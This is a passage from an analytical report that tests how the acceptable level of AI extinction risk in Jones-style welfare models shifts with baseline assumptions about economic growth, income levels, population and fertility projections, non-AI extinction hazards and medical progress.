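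The historical 2% growth rate includes almost no AI, but extrapolating it to a society that turns AI down assumes that some other invention would take AI's place. Growiec and Prettner class AI as a general purpose technology, one that spreads through every sector, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Their other examples are the steam engine, electricity and computers. Growth since 1870 came from a succession of such technologies, and no country in the growth records turned down the next one.

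There is a case for that assumption, since much of the talent and money now going into AI would otherwise go elsewhere, perhaps into biotechnology or energy. But economists who think growth depends on an expanding research effort would expect growth to slow as the supply of new researchers runs out, and AI is the most obvious substitute for them. In the kind of model Jones has in mind, growth of 10% requires the number of researchers, human or artificial, to rise at least five times as fast as it has so far, and growth would eventually stop if that number stopped rising.

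The choice of baseline has a limited effect on the cutoff. If giving up AI lowered baseline growth from 2% to 1.5%, the cutoff would be 5.9%. If it halved growth, the cutoff would be 7.3%. Even if growth stopped completely, the cutoff would be 12.2%, which is below many published estimates of the danger from AI.

The correction could briefly reverse. Growiec and Prettner point out that firms may have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and productivity can stagnate or fall in the meantime. During those years an economy without AI might grow slightly faster than one that is adopting it. Since the early years count most in the reference case, a long and costly adjustment would reduce the cutoff. Jones's model rules this out by assuming 10% growth from the first day.

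### What a US growth rate hides

Jones calibrated the reference case to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. He notes that people in poor countries, and poorer Americans, would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The table uses his formula to show how this willingness varies with consumption, assuming γ = 2 and AI growth of 10% for everyone. The last column uses the 2.6% growth that Guillemette projects for large emerging economies.

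| Consumption relative to the US average | Value of a year of life (v) | Cutoff, 2% baseline growth | Cutoff, 2.6% baseline growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2/3 | 3.7 | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 17.2% | 13.9% |

The median OECD country has about two-thirds of US output per person, so even among rich countries the typical cutoff is closer to 7% than 5%. Faster growth in emerging economies lowers the cutoff, because people there would gain more without AI, but their starting income has a larger effect. Someone with half the average US income would accept about twice as much risk as the average American if both countries grew at the same rate, and 1.6 times as much if their country grew by 2.6% and the United States by 2%.

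Using a world average does not solve the problem, because it ignores the fact that poorer people have the most to gain. Suppose half the population consumes at the US level and the other half consumes half as much. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing gets a cutoff of 7.4%, but treating everyone as consuming the average lowers it to 6.6%.

The higher cutoffs also depend on poor countries sharing fully in AI growth, which is doubtful. In the OECD scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa closes only about 0.7% of its gap with the United States each year, compared with 2% for advanced economies, because of weaker institutions and less open markets. The same obstacles could slow the spread of AI. If AI raised growth in such a country to 5% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff for someone on half the US average would fall from 10.0% to 6.7%.

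The formula also breaks down at low incomes. Below about $11,000 a year, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones notes that this makes little sense, since people would give up their consumption to stay alive and consume. Below about $5,700, it implies that life is worse than death. Living standards in the least developed countries are about one-fiftieth of the American level, so a global version of the reference case would need a different growth rate and a different account of how wellbeing depends on consumption.

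## Population projections

Population affects a baseline by determining how many people's wellbeing a planner adds up and by supplying the researchers whose ideas make people richer. If population follows the same path with and without AI, switching between demographers' widely differing projections moves the reference cutoff by less than one percentage point. A shortage of researchers could raise the cutoff to about 8%. The cutoff changes far more if AI affects how many children people have.

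### A peak in the 2080s, or much sooner

The United Nations (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than it projected a decade earlier. John Wilmoth, the head of the UN's Population Division, put the chance of a peak this century at about 80% (Los Angeles Times, *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024). The UN updates its projections every two years (Our World in Data, *Peak global population and other key findings*, 2024), so a new edition was due in 2026, but in October 2026 the Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

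Most of the uncertainty comes from the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the world rate at 2.24, down from 5 in 1950, and projects that it will drop below 2.1 around 2050. A rate of about 2.1, called the replacement rate, keeps a population stable in the long run. Even for 2050, population projections range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion.

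The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate. Their abstract describes separate downward trends in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, with none levelling off (Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). They put the world's replacement rate at 2.2. Fernández-Villaverde explains in AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* that selective abortion and deaths among young women push the rate above 2.1 in poorer countries.

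Recent birth records give some support to projections lower than the UN's. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. For Turkey, the UN projected roughly 1,046,000 births in 2026, but the national statistics office counted 895,374 in 2025, according to the Turkish newspaper article *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* in Sözcü. Worldwide, the number of children under five fell from 674 million in 2019 to 646 million in 2024, according to the input data in *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025).

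The UN could still be right about the 2080s despite today's shortfall, because fertility might recover. The UN expects some recovery where fertility is lowest. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's projections for 2038 with those of a neural network trained on past fertility. Of 44 countries and territories with fewer than 1.5 children per woman in 2023, the UN expects nine to climb back above that level. In the network's central forecasts, the group's average fertility rises slightly, but none of the 44 reaches 1.5. Another 14 countries fall below 1.5 in those forecasts, twice as many as in the UN's projections.

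### Centuries below replacement

The welfare models have an infinite time horizon, but few demographers project past 2100. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, found that the existing long-run projections were a decade old and that none had quantified a return from low fertility to replacement. They added scenarios in which fertility stays low and scenarios in which it returns to replacement. Geruso and Spears (2023) consider sustained depopulation a likely possibility, since two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is too low to prevent it. It would happen if the birth rates that most people now regard as normal continued for a few centuries.

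The table shows how quickly that could happen. It starts from the UN's projection of 10.2 billion people in 2100 and assumes a replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman, generations 30 years apart and a constant age structure.

| Children per woman | Each generation relative to the last | Yearly change | Population in 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | None | 10.2 billion |
| 1.8 | 86% | −0.5% | 2.2 billion |
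| 1.5 | 71% | −1.1% | 350 million |
| 1.3 | 62% | −1.6% | 84 million |

Differences between population projections matter greatly to a planner who does not discount the future. If today's population shrank by 1.1% a year forever, all future life would total only about 90 years for each person now alive. A stable population with a 1.1% yearly chance of extinction would have the same total on average. The argument that extinction would destroy an astronomical number of future lives therefore assumes that fertility recovers at some point.

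Population in the distant future hardly matters to a planner who discounts at 2% a year, because a year of life in 2400 gets less than 0.1% of the weight of a year today. Whether population rises or falls over the next century matters much more.

### Counting people

In Jones's formula, the effective discount rate is time preference minus population growth. With a time preference of 2%, a constant population gives the reference case and its cutoff of 4.9%. If the birth rate is one percentage point lower both with and without AI, population shrinks by 1% a year and the effective rate rises to 3%. The calculation is then:

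- Baseline: 7/0.03 − 1/0.05 = 213.3
- With AI: 7/0.03 − 1/0.13 = 225.6
- Cutoff: 1 − 213.3/225.6 = 5.5%

The cutoff rises because most of the extra wellbeing from AI comes in the next few decades, while extinction also eliminates the wellbeing of later years. With fewer people alive in those later years, extinction eliminates less wellbeing.

In a constant population where 1% of people die each year, a one-point drop in the growth rate means that births stop altogether. In a real population, the same rate of decline would come partly from a higher death rate, because low fertility leaves a larger share of people in old age. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the growth rate.

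A constant rate also can't describe a population that grows for decades and then declines. The next table therefore adds up wellbeing year by year along several population paths, each starting at 8.2 billion people and unaffected by AI.

| Population path | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4.9% |
| Rises to 10.3 billion over 60 years, then stays there | 4.8% |
| Rises to 10.3 billion over 60 years, then falls by 1% a year | 5.2% |
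| Rises to 9 billion over 30 years, then falls by 1% a year | 5.5% |
| Falls by 1% a year from now on | 5.5% |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projected population peak differs from the UN's by 1.3 billion people and three decades, but the cutoff changes by at most 0.7 percentage points. Lowering baseline growth from 2% to 1.5% changes the cutoff more than most of these population paths do.

The effect can reverse in other models. A reader can also treat Growiec and Prettner's discount rates as time preference minus population growth. If time preference is 2%, their 1% column describes a population growing by 1% a year, and their 3% column describes a population shrinking by 1% a year. With γ = 1.5 and AI growth of 30%, switching from the growing to the shrinking population raises the cutoff from 0.22% to 0.28%. With γ = 1, it lowers the cutoff from 69% to 45%, because wellbeing then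 has no ceiling and a smaller population means fewer people to enjoy the wealth AI would bring in the distant future.

Person-affecting models count only people now alive. In the reference case with a 2% time preference, this population shrinks by 1% a year as people die, so the cutoff is again 5.5%, regardless of fertility.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

All these figures assume that income per person grows by 2% a year however many people there are. *Semi-endogenous growth theory* gives a reason to doubt that. According to the theory, people become richer because researchers discover new ideas, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. A simple version is

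growth rate of ideas = θ × R ÷ A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas, and θ is a constant. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For simplicity, suppose income per person rises in proportion to A.

For growth to stay constant, R has to rise as fast as A^β. Long-run growth therefore equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by β. For example, if β is 3, income growth of 2% a year requires 6% more researchers every year. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, income growth would eventually settle at a third of a percent.

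If the number of researchers instead stopped growing today, income growth would start at 2% a year and fall to 0.5% after 50 years and 0.3% after 100, when people would be 1.9 times as rich as today. Income would keep rising without limit, but ever more slowly.

*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) quotes Jones's observation that growth models usually assume a constant or growing population. In a 2022 paper, Jones modeled a shrinking population instead and found that living standards level off while the number of people keeps falling. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a falling population means fewer inputs to new ideas, so knowledge stagnates.

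The equation shows why. If the number of researchers falls at a yearly rate η and growth starts at g0, income per person can never rise above

(1 + β × g0/η)^(1/β)

times its current level. With β = 3, growth starting at 2% and researchers declining by 1% a year, the limit is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9. A limit exists even if ideas never get harder to find, because a population that shrinks towards zero produces only a finite amount of research.

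The table adds a population decline of 1% a year to the reference case, both with and without AI. In the baseline, research falls as the population does. Growth with AI stays at 10% a year, on the assumption that software can replace the missing researchers.

| Growth without AI | Income after 100 years, relative to today | Eventual limit | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year forever | 7.4 | None | 5.5% |
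| Ideas never get harder to find (β = 0) | 3.5 | 7.4 | 6.2% |
| β = 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.0% |
| β = 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 8.0% |

In this model, the loss of researchers raises the cutoff more than the loss of people does. At β = 3, most of the rise occurs because the number of researchers stops growing, rather than because it then declines. The cutoff would be 7.8% even if the population and the number of researchers stayed constant.

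If the theory is right, some official growth forecasts may be too optimistic. The OECD's projection to 2100, for example, has frontier technology improving by 1% a year throughout, although the UN expects population growth to end before then.

### Replacing the missing researchers

Because most people are not researchers, a country with a shrinking population could sustain its research for a time by training a larger share of its people to do it. If population fell by 1% a year, a fivefold rise in that share would keep the number of researchers from falling for about 160 years. With β = 3, keeping growth at 2% would require the share to rise by 7% a year, so it would reach five times its starting level in 23 years. The share cannot exceed 100%, so raising it would postpone the slowdown but not prevent it.

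Many people who could do research also never get the education or the job they would need. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports a forecast that 54% of the world's babies will be born in sub-Saharan Africa by 2100, up from 29% in 2021. Whether the number of researchers falls with births will therefore depend heavily on African schools and universities. Better access to education and research jobs could keep research growing for decades after world population peaks, the decades that matter most in the reference case.

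Fertility may also recover. South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years in a row, but only to about 0.8 children per woman. If population settled at a lower level, income would no longer have a ceiling, but it would still grow slowly unless the number of researchers rose.

Technology could also make up for missing workers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarising a 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, argues that the economic effect of these demographic changes will also depend on technology and policy, citing China, which leads the world in developing and adopting robots while its population declines. This is a good reason to doubt that a shrinking population must become poorer, but it applies less to a baseline that rules out advanced AI, the most obvious substitute for the missing workers and researchers.

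### If AI brought the births back

The calculations so far assume that AI has no effect on population. Suppose instead that the birth rate falls by one point without AI but stays the same with it. The baseline is then worth 213.3, as in the first calculation, while the future with AI is worth the original 341.7. The cutoff rises to 37.6%.

The cutoff is 34.4% for AI that restores births in a population shrinking by 1% a year, and also for AI that removes a 1% yearly hazard of extinction. The two cutoffs match exactly because a population certain to shrink by 1% a year has the same expected size as a constant one with a 1% yearly chance of dying out. Faster economic growth contributes very little, and the cutoff would still be 34.4% if AI restored births without making anyone richer.

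This result holds only if, among other things, the planner regards it as a loss when people are never born. Many people do not, and a planner with a person-affecting view would stay at 5.5%.

The decline would also have to start soon. If population first rose to 9 billion over 30 years and AI prevented only the decline that followed, the cutoff would be 23.6%. If the same 1% decline began after the UN's later peak, the cutoff would be 15.9%. How long the decline lasts matters less. If the decline started now but births recovered after 50 years and population then held steady at its reduced size, the cutoff would still be about 30%.

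The hardest condition to satisfy is that AI, and nothing else, raises fertility. Greater wealth probably wouldn't raise it, since Jones himself observes that people have fewer children as they get richer. Singapore is among the most prosperous countries in Asia and pays large incentives to parents, yet Aris reports that its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations accounts for the worldwide decline, and suggest that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. AI would have to change that, perhaps by taking over much of the work of raising children. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it yet.

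AI could just as easily reduce births, for example by making life without children more attractive. The reference case is very sensitive to changes in the birth rate. Starting from a constant population, if AI raised the birth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the cutoff would double to 9.7%. Lowering the birth rate by the same amount would reduce the cutoff to 0.02%, because the loss of those births would cancel almost all the benefit of 10% growth.

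## Estimates of extinction risk from causes other than AI

Without advanced AI, humanity could still be wiped out by a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the yearly extinction risk from natural causes is below about 0.007%, and it is probably far lower. There is no such record for dangers that people create, and published judgements imply yearly hazards (μ) from about 0.001% to 0.09%. In the reference case, a hazard of 0.07% a year, based on Toby Ord's estimates, gives a risk cutoff of 4.9% if AI leaves the hazard in place and 8.2% if AI removes it.

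### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a rate, and a list of known natural hazards might miss some. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using humanity's age. If the yearly hazard from all natural causes is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a hazard of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Humanity has survived that long, so a hazard that high is very implausible.

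They bounded the hazard rate, μ, by asking how high it could be before humanity's survival became too unlikely. Setting e^(−μt), the probability of surviving t years, to one in ten gives μ = 2.3/t, and setting it to one in a million gives μ = 13.8/t. The table shows the resulting limits on the yearly chance of extinction.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Looser standard (one in ten) | Strict standard (one in a million) |
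|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. The "one in ten" doesn't mean a 10% chance that the rate exceeds the limit, because that chance would depend on what someone believed before looking at the record. The longer records give tighter limits, but only if earlier human species faced similar dangers to modern humans.

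Even the strict limit for modern humans hardly affects the reference case. If AI removed a natural hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 5.2%. With a hazard of 1 in 87,000, it would stay at 4.9%.

### Only survivors can look back

An obvious objection to this method is that only a surviving species can study its own history, so anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived. If people needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would see a survival record at least that long, however dangerous the world had been.

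Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much this could distort their limits. In their simplest model, the ability to study the past has the same chance of arising each year. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the strict limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The distortion is small because species that survive a high extinction rate would tend to have a short record of survival when they begin to study it. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and their scientists would typically find a record of about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the extinction rate is low.

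The objection succeeds only if science almost never arises early. In the extreme version, science takes exactly 200,000 years to arise, so the record of human survival provides no information about the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving that long (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have developed much sooner.

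They support this reply with archaeology. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. This evidence falls far short of showing that science could have developed within 10,000 years, but the reply only requires the chance of that to be greater than 1 in 500 million.

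The objection applies less to evidence from other species, since people could still study them if they had gone extinct. The highest estimate the three researchers cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Species in the human family typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are consistent with the limits.

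Very large volcanic eruptions are a possible exception. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. That rate would exceed the looser limit if every such eruption caused human extinction. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

### Where the record stops

Humanity's survival record is evidence only about dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so it cannot rule out a high risk from nuclear weapons, which are less than a century old. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his odds would put the extinction risk that year at more than four times the strict limit on natural risk.

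Some natural dangers may also have grown. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Even so, the record implies that natural disease could pose a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the strict limit allows.

For everything else, modellers have to rely on judgement. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known estimates. They refer to existential catastrophe within 100 years, which includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, as the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

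Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts debated such risks for four months. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the superforecasters' median estimates by cause. Extinction here means a fall in world population below 5,000 by 2100. A third set of estimates, from *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, is based on June 2022 forecasts from the site Metaculus and includes near-extinction.

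| Cause | Ord, 100 years | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Metaculus, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.004% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.002% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | 0.01% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Everything else except AI | 5.3% | – | 0.17% |
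| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 1.56% |
| Total | 16.7% | 1% | 1.9% (sum of causes) |

The tournament's experts were more worried: their median estimate of the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 was 6%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI specialists among them put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, but their estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300. Over half of the risk Ord assigns to causes other than AI comes from unforeseen dangers and from a group of other dangers that includes nanotechnology, dystopian governments and microbes brought back from other planets. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found Ord's estimates for these two categories surprisingly high compared with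 his others.

In the 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris), Ord explained why he considers engineered pandemics much more dangerous than natural ones. Evolution favours germs that spread, so natural germs kill their hosts only when doing so helps them spread or doesn't hinder it, but a weapons programme or a cult could design a germ to kill as many people as possible.

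One of the tournament's teams argued that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the worst biological weapon. This is the main reason to expect survivors, and it is a good argument against extinction, but a weaker one against an unrecoverable collapse, which Ord also counts. The difference in definitions therefore explains some of the gap between the estimates, though probably not a factor of 300.

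The tournament is also weakest on this question. Its funders worried that discussing engineered pandemics in detail could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left the topic out of the main debate and asked about it once, in a survey afterwards.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult too. A Metaculus user who predicts survival loses nothing by being wrong, because points are worthless if everyone is dead. Growiec and Prettner note that this probably makes the site's forecasts too optimistic. For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers tried to avoid the problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed such questions with each other before.

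*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the disagreement changed the other's views much in four months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. A modeller therefore can't use anyone's track record to choose between the estimates.

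Newer figures do not narrow the range. Growiec and Prettner cite a Metaculus average, as of March 2026, of 5% for extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100. About three percentage points of that come from AI, which leaves about 2% for everything else, compared with 0.3% in the June 2022 figures. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thinks the risk from climate change has fallen since his book, the risk from nuclear war has risen, and the news on pandemics is mixed. Nuclear war and climate change were such a small part of his total that even large changes in those risks would barely alter the baseline.

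Metaculus also has a question on extinction alone, *Human extinction by 2100*, which jzima opened in 2017. The forecast there is 1%, not 5%. The two figures are consistent if "almost extinction" means a fall in population to below 400 million, about 5% of today's level. Metaculus users give a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of such a fall, and 22% of 5% is 1.1%. Most of the 5% would then cover disasters that humanity survives.

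### Why AI's share cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting AI's share from the total seems to give the risk in a world without AI. With Ord's estimates, that is 16.7% minus 10%, or 6.7%. Over a century, this corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.07% a year.

Growiec and Prettner describe Ord's one-in-six estimate as the probability of extinction by 2100, but he meant the probability of existential catastrophe over 100 years, which includes dystopias and collapses that people survive. Spreading the 6.7% risk from causes other than AI over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 would raise the yearly hazard from 0.07% to 0.09%. Counting only extinction would lower it by an unknown amount.

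Subtraction also overlooks the fact that humanity can go extinct only once. If AI killed everyone in 2050, no pandemic could do so in 2080, although that pandemic might well happen in a world without AI. When AI and the other causes are independent, the risk without AI is

1 − (1 − total risk) ÷ (1 − AI risk).

Ord's figures for total risk and AI risk imply a 7.4% risk from other causes (1 − 0.833/0.9), while combining his separate estimates for those causes gives 8.7%. The difference may come from rounding, since he meant his numbers to show orders of magnitude and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

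The gap is wider for the superforecasters. Their total minus AI is 0.62%, but their estimates for the other causes add up to only 0.09%. The organisers asked about the total separately, and medians from separate questions need not add up. The total also covers causes they didn't ask about individually. For the experts, subtracting 3% from 6% mixes two groups, because the 3% comes from AI specialists alone.

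Causes also overlap. When forecasters in the tournament described how AI might kill most people, they mentioned biological weapons and nuclear war started by military AI. It is unclear whether such a war belongs under AI or under nuclear war. MichaelA similarly questions whether Ord's 10% includes people misusing AI or AI upsetting the nuclear balance. If an AI system helped terrorists design a germ, Ord's table might list the result under engineered pandemics, but a world without AI would not face that danger.

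War between great powers also affects several categories of risk. Ord thinks it adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, mostly by making other disasters more likely, so his table doesn't list it separately. If competition over AI makes such a war more likely, some of the risk attributed to other causes comes from AI.

The hardest problem is that a "non-AI" estimate may assume that AI exists. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord split his 10% into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. His estimates for pandemics and war therefore average over worlds with such AI and worlds without it. (The 20%, not the 10%, is also the number to compare with a risk cutoff, since the cutoff applies to AI that society actually deploys.)

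This averaging can hide a large difference in the reference cutoff. As a rough calculation, suppose AI arrives in half of cases and doubles the risk from all other causes when it does. An average risk of 6.7% then means 4.4% without AI and 8.9% with it, and the cutoff is 2.7%. If AI instead halves the risk, the same average means 8.9% without AI and 4.4% with it, and the cutoff is 7.2%. Both cutoffs are consistent with Ord's published numbers.

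### The cutoff for each estimate

The next table converts the estimates to yearly hazards and adds each one to the reference case. The last column assumes that AI removes the hazard completely. If AI left it unchanged, the cutoff would be 4.9% or 5.0% in every row.

| Estimate | Risk from other causes | Yearly hazard | Cutoff if AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, adding causes | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
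| Metaculus, June 2022, adding causes | 0.3% by 2100 | 0.004% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters, by subtraction | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 5.3% |
| Metaculus, March 2026, by subtraction | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 6.2% |
| Experts, by subtraction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 6.8% |
| Ord, by subtraction | 6.7% in 100 years | 0.07% | 8.2% |
| Ord, combining causes | 8.7% in 100 years | 0.09% | 9.2% |

The hazards differ by a factor of almost 80, but the highest cutoff is less than twice the lowest. The cutoff would be 14.8% if Ord's 6.7% were three times too low, and 6.0% if it were three times too high. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a sufficiently sceptical reader could put the total existential risk this century at one in 1,000 instead of one in six. Other causes would then barely affect the cutoff.

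Even well-designed AI probably wouldn't remove the whole hazard. With Ord's figures, the cutoff would be 6.5% if AI prevented only engineered pandemics, and 3.3% if it doubled the risk of engineered pandemics and changed no other risk. Better evidence about AI's effect on biological weapons would therefore help a modeller more than a more precise estimate of the total hazard.

Whether the hazard lasts matters much less. Ord believes humanity cannot remain in its present danger for more than a few centuries, so he would not extend a hazard of 0.07% a year indefinitely. But if the hazard disappeared after 100 years even without AI, the cutoff would fall only from 8.2% to 7.7%, because of discounting.

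The risk of disasters that leave survivors may matter as much as the risk of extinction. The superforecasters put the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period by 2100 at about 9%, and the chance of extinction at 1%. Subtracting AI's share and the risk of extinction from other causes leaves about 6.3%. If each of these disasters permanently reduced the population by a tenth, a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would treat them like an extinction hazard of about 0.008% a year. That is the same as the non-AI extinction hazard found by subtracting AI's share from the superforecasters' total.

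## Mortality trends and medical progress without AI

If AI halved the death rate, the cutoff in the reference case would rise from 4.9% to 29.0%, a bigger change than any of the growth forecasts produce. This calculation assumes that medicine without AI never lowers the death rate. If medicine without AI could halve the death rate 30 years later, the cutoff would be 15.3%, and if it could do so immediately, the cutoff would be 4.3%. Life expectancy has been rising slowly in rich countries, so halving the death rate within 30 years without AI looks unlikely unless someone finds a way to slow ageing.

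### Why longer lives count for so much

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wellbeing a person can get from wealth in a year, but each extra year of life adds another full year of wellbeing. Jones describes mortality reductions as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change the chance that a person is alive.

Someone who faces a 1% chance of death each year has a 61% chance of surviving the next 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that chance to 78%. A one-time 22% risk of death would cancel the gain, regardless of the person's income.

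In the reference case, halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A constant flow of wellbeing is then worth 67 times one year's flow instead of 50 times, a third more. A gamble that yields a third more if it succeeds is worth taking at any extinction risk below 25%. Adding AI's faster growth raises the cutoff to 29.0%.

The curvature of utility matters much less once AI also saves lives. With γ = 3, Jones's cutoff for extinction risk rises from 1.9% to 26.5%, close to the result for γ = 2. With γ = 1.01, it rises from 35% to 57%.

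Some people would dispute that a 150th year of life is worth as much as a 50th. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which it is unfortunate to die before about 70 but living far beyond that age adds little. This view would make the best launch date for AI much later. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing today mostly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people in poor health still value their lives, but it can't show how people would value life past 200.

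### Halving the death rate at every age

Jones assumes the same death rate at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double every eight years in adulthood, so halving them at every age would make a 70-year-old about as likely to die as a 62-year-old is now, and would add about eight years to life expectancy.

If AI raised life expectancy in the reference case from 100 years to 108, the cutoff would be 8.5%, not 29.0%. (The 8.5% and the other reference-case results below that Jones did not publish are new calculations using his formulas.) Curing several major diseases might achieve that much. A cutoff near 29% requires AI to double life expectancy by slowing or reversing ageing, so the baseline should also be judged by when medicine without AI would double life expectancy, not by when it would halve the death rate of 70-year-olds.

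### Longer lives or more people

Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean that population grows faster forever. His planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive and gives a year of life the same weight whether an old person or a new one lives it. AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point and left the death rate unchanged would therefore have the same cutoff of 29.0%.

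The cutoff then depends on what happens to births. Suppose time preference is 2% and population would be constant without AI. If the number of babies born each year stayed the same after AI halved the death rate, population would gradually double, and the cutoff would be 21.0%. If people had fewer children, so that population stayed constant, the cutoff would fall back to 4.9%, because the planner would see no benefit in the longer lives.

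Jones anticipates part of this objection with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed number of years. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it. The result therefore doesn't require endless population growth, though the population still has to become larger.

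A planner who counts only people now alive avoids the problem, because births don't enter the calculation. With a 2% time preference, halving mortality raises that planner's cutoff from 5.5% to 21.6%. The case for taking risks to extend life is therefore more secure on this person-affecting view than on Jones's.

### A baseline in which medicine stands still

The reference case assumes that growth continues forever without AI but that the death rate never falls. This combination is odd because it means people become seven times richer within a century without getting better medicine.

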